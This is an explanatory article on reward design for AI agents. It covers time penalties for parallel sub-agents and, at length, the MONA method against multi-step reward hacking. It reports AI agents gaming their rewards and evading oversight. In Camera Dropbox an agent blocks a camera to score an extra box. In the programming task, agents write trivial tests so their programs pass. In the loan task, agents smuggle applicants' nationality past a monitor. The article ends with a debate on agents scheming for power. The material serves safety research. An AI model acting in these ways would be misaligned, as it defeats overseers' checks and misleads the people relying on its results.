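Penalizing elapsed time discourages delay directly. MiniMax's *Forge*, which describes the company's training system, argues that agents trained only for correctness can be slow because nothing encourages them to work in parallel. Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* describes a reward that MiniMax bases on wall-clock completion time. Such a reward favours packing only when it saves time, but a slow server can lower the reward for a good decision, which makes learning noisier.

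Counting parallel calls or agents is a poor substitute for measuring time. *SwarmBench* (2026) tested models that direct several sub-agents, each working on part of a task. Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once, but Gemini 3 Flash, which ran only a moderate number, saved the most time relative to running them one after another. In contrast, *W&D* (2026) reports that prompting research agents to make several tool calls per turn can reduce turns, delays and total tokens together.

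A designer can also count only the longest chain of work that has to happen in order. If three sub-agents write 500, 800 and 1,000 tokens in parallel, the longest chain is 1,000 tokens, although the total is 2,300. *Parason* (2026) includes a penalty based on this length in its reward. The length doesn't depend on server speed, but penalizing it can encourage an agent to use more tokens in total, because work outside the longest chain isn't counted. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) counts tool calls the same way, but only to evaluate its agents. It cautions that a chain with fewer steps doesn't necessarily take less time, because tools run at different speeds and compete for resources.

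Moonshot AI's later model, Kimi K2.5, learned to direct sub-agents with temporary rewards for working in parallel. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes it, the reward was

task performance + λ₁ × parallel speed-up + λ₂ × sub-agents finishing their work

Here λ₁ and λ₂ are weights, unrelated to the λ in PPO. Both fell to zero during training, so the agent could explore parallel work early on but couldn't keep earning rewards by starting unnecessary sub-agents. By the end, this reward depended only on task performance, with no bonus or penalty for unnecessary sub-agents.

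## Training an agent to care about one step at a time

In most of the earlier cases, a designer wanted a long horizon and shortened it by accident. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) deliberately shortens it to a single step to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer wouldn't have wanted. Some hacks take only one action, as when a chatbot flatters the person who rates its answers. MONA targets multi-step hacks, which need at least two steps that wouldn't earn the reward separately.

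People usually fix a hack by noticing the bad behaviour and changing the reward, but this works only if someone can tell that the behaviour is bad. The Go program AlphaGo once played a move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Winning at Go has an exact definition, so the reward for that move was right. With an imperfect reward, an equally baffling plan could be brilliant or a hack, and an overseer might not know which.

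### Approval instead of later rewards

MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". A MONA agent in state s picks the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

In MONA, later rewards have no weight, as if the discount factor were 0. The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much an action improves the agent's prospects. The overseer can be a person, a written rule or another model, but it has to score the action without using the actual results. An ordinary agent that writes a sales email can be rewarded after the customer replies, whereas a MONA overseer has to score the email on how promising it looks.

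Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent choosing an action has an incentive to influence the action's immediate result and the rewards for that step, but not any later state or reward. The agent can still gain by making a poor action look good to the overseer, but not by using one step to set up a trick for a later one.

A one-step agent can still do well at a long task. If the approval equals the next state's value under the best policy, reward plus approval equals that policy's Q-value, so the best single step is also the best step in the long run. If the approval comes from an expert's value function instead, the agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. Accuracy matters more for approval than for potential-based shaping bonuses, which cancel over a full return. A MONA agent's objective covers only one step, so errors in the approval don't cancel and can change which action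 is best.

### A camera that the agent can block

The longest tasks in the paper take place in Camera Dropbox, a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points per move, and an episode lasts at most 50 moves. The designer wants only one box in the hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera's view and then push both boxes in.

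Suppose the direct solution takes 5 moves and the hack takes 15. The direct solution then earns 0.95 and the hack earns 1.85, so an agent that counts rewards over all 50 moves should block the camera.

Farquhar and colleagues set the approval to the value function of the best policy under a corrected reward, which subtracts a point for the second box. They then used dynamic programming to compute the behaviour of agents with horizons from 1 to 50 moves. With perfect approval, the one-step agent behaved as intended, and hacking became more likely as the horizon grew.

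When random errors were added to the approval, agents with short horizons often failed the task, those with medium horizons did what the designer wanted, and those with long horizons hacked. Even with large errors, at least one horizon gave good performance without hacking.

The small time penalty helps explain why short horizons failed. Approval for a move towards the goal is only 0.02 higher than for a move away from it. If each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.9, one of the levels tested, the agent picks the better move about 51% of the time. A longer horizon helps because it can include the real point for a box. With no approval at all, agents also needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but they hacked less than agents with very noisy approval, where random errors can make moves towards a hack look attractive.

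The safe horizons lie between the length of the intended solution and the length of the hack. A larger grid, which makes both longer, gave similar results. In another version, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera, and needing more boxes allowed a longer horizon without hacking. In a real task, nobody knows how long the shortest hack is, so the designer has to make a cautious guess.

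The results also held for neural networks trained with PPO. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from the original team's released data. Ordinary PPO hacked in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while MONA hacked in none and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from a policy that always hacked, and the policy unlearned the hack, so MONA doesn't work only by keeping agents from discovering hacks.

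### Two tasks for a language model

Farquhar and colleagues also trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on two tasks with two steps each. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also counted towards the first.

In the programming task, the model wrote ten tests for a problem and then a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much they covered. The program's reward was the share of the model's own tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. Over ten runs of each method, agents trained the ordinary way wrote correct but trivial tests, and programs that passed them without solving the problem. These agents earned more measured reward than the MONA agents but did worse on a separate set of good tests.

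In the loan task, the model summarised an application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any reference to the applicant's nationality. In the invented data, cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A right decision scored 1 and a wrong one scored −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

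Ordinary agents scored above the 0.4 limit, although the monitor found almost no references to nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, these agents' scores fell sharply, so they had been passing on the information indirectly. MONA agents scored close to the limit, and changing the nationality made no difference. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded references to nationality instead of penalising them. Ordinary agents still hid the information, so the monitor's penalty can't be the main reason they hid it.

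A third task, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, was inconclusive. Ordinary agents tried ways to collude but didn't keep using them, so there was no lasting hack for MONA to prevent.

### What counts as a step

Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when the agent gets a reward or a response from the environment that it could react to. In the programming task, writing the tests is one step and writing the program is another. Suppose a designer lets the model write both in one response and adds the two rewards. The numbers below are illustrative, except that the test score has a tenth of the program's weight, as in the experiment.

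| Tests | Reward for tests | Reward for program | Counts towards the tests, two steps | Counts towards the tests, one merged step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.69 |
| Trivial | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 1.09 |

With two steps, MONA removes the reason to prefer trivial tests but adds no reason to prefer thorough ones, because the test score ignores coverage. The model's existing habits therefore probably helped. When the two steps are merged into one, MONA's objective equals the ordinary return, so the model should write trivial tests. This is the same strategy as before, but it now takes only one step, and MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks.

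The same thing happens if a step grows from one tool call to a whole task. A single turn can already contain a program with many commands, which can cover several stages of a plan. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah note in *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, a blog post about the paper, that the agent has an incentive to use its single step as fully as it can. They chose single steps because one action gives an agent fewer ways to interfere with its evaluation and less scope to do damage, but both reasons get weaker as steps get larger.

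The paper recommends making each step no longer than the overseer can evaluate accurately, and shorter, with a safety margin, than the agent would need to cause unacceptable harm. Steps could be long for a weak agent but might have to be very short for one far more capable than people, and nobody knows how short.

Shrinking the step makes the agent depend more on the overseer. Each action then changes the future by less, so the overseer has to detect smaller differences, just as a Q-network does when a robot acts more often. If each move in the grid became ten smaller moves with a penalty of 0.001 each, the gap between a good move and a bad one would fall from 0.02 to 0.002, and the overseer would have ten times as many moves to judge. In a reply below the blog post, the team recommends against very small steps for an agent that uses a computer. They suggest perhaps 100 actions per step if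 each action is only about ten tokens, enough to click a button.

A designer can also keep the step small and extend the horizon to M steps, so that the agent counts its rewards over those steps plus an approval at the end. In a predictable world like the grid, ten steps of one move cover the same behaviour as one step of ten moves, so the results for different horizons also roughly show the effect of step size. For a robot, the protection depends on how much time the M steps cover, so M has to change with the step length.

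This cut-off is stricter than a discount. A discount only shrinks rewards beyond the horizon, so a large enough reward could still make a long hack worthwhile. With a cut-off, the same reward has no direct weight. It can still affect the present choice indirectly, because that choice depends on what the agent will do next, and the agent's later choices will take into account rewards beyond the present horizon.

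A longer horizon doesn't always bring more reward either. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. A one-step agent takes the first path and earns 91 in total. A two-step agent compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and gets −91. Farquhar and colleagues use an example with these totals to explain why they can't guarantee that shortening the horizon rules out a given class of hacks. An agent can also start a long hack because the first steps happen to look good in the short term, and then need only a short horizon to finish it.

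### An overseer who doesn't wait for results

A one-step objective doesn't help if the approval depends on later outcomes. In another version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model and based the approval on how well the copy's decision scored. The agent learned to influence the copy through the summary, and nationality affected decisions again.

The paper ranks six ways of producing the approval by safety. In the safest, the overseer predicts whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the task personally. In the least safe, the overseer plays out the whole task and scores the action by its real results, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. The paper suggests that the best choice will often be to predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without observing what the agent does next.

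Step size also affects what the overseer judges. In its reply about computer use, the team recommends showing the overseer the immediate result of each action, which should prevent many simple mistakes. That result is the next page if a step is one click, but if a step is a whole project, it is the finished project, and the overseer is judging outcomes again.

Heath tested Camera Dropbox with an overseer that learned its judgement from examples. One classifier predicted the chance of intended behaviour, another predicted the chance of hacking, and the approval was the first minus the second. The best run had no hacking, but the agent behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. An agent that usually fails to push a box into the hole is unlikely to manage the longer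 hack, so although Heath tried horizons of 1 and 4 moves, the results don't show which horizons are safe with a learned overseer.

### Objections and replies

Byrnes (2025), in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, rejects MONA mainly because it would limit what an agent can do. Farquhar and colleagues agree that MONA can reduce performance, since an agent won't learn a brilliant plan that its overseer can't appreciate. In 2025 they advised against using it on the systems that existed then, whose hacks people could still find and fix. They see it as preparation for much more capable systems. Google DeepMind (2025) includes MONA in its safety research as a way to keep AI systems' long-term plans understandable.

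In the comments on the blog post, a reader asked why the overseer shouldn't just choose the actions. The team replied that MONA agents' scores on the real goal rose during training, so they became better than the model they started from. The loan task supports this better than the programming task, where the prompt told the model to be a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

Another reader worried that agents would learn to impress the overseer instead of doing anything useful. The reply gives the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. If the overseer mistakenly approves a click on the menu, the overseer can approve going back at the next step, so the agent wastes some time but still makes the booking. This works for mistakes that the overseer notices and the agent can undo.

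Training on short horizons also doesn't guarantee a short-sighted agent. Language models learn to predict one token at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might reason about its own goals and use one step to commit its future self to them, a related concern they associate with Richard Ngo. MONA doesn't reward this, but it could still happen.

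How much MONA adds also depends on how long a period rewards cover in ordinary training. In the comments on Byrnes's post, Rohin Shah, one of MONA's developers, argued that current rewards cover too short a period for an agent to gain by secretly seeking power. Byrnes replied that future systems might plan as people do, without such a limit, and gave the example of a 10-year-old with a 30-year career plan. Another commenter expected rewards to cover a year or more as AI takes on longer tasks, and doubted that many of these tasks would divide easily into small steps. If this commenter is right, designers who use MONA will have to choose between steps large enough for a hack to fit inside one and steps so small that the overseer can't tell which ones help.
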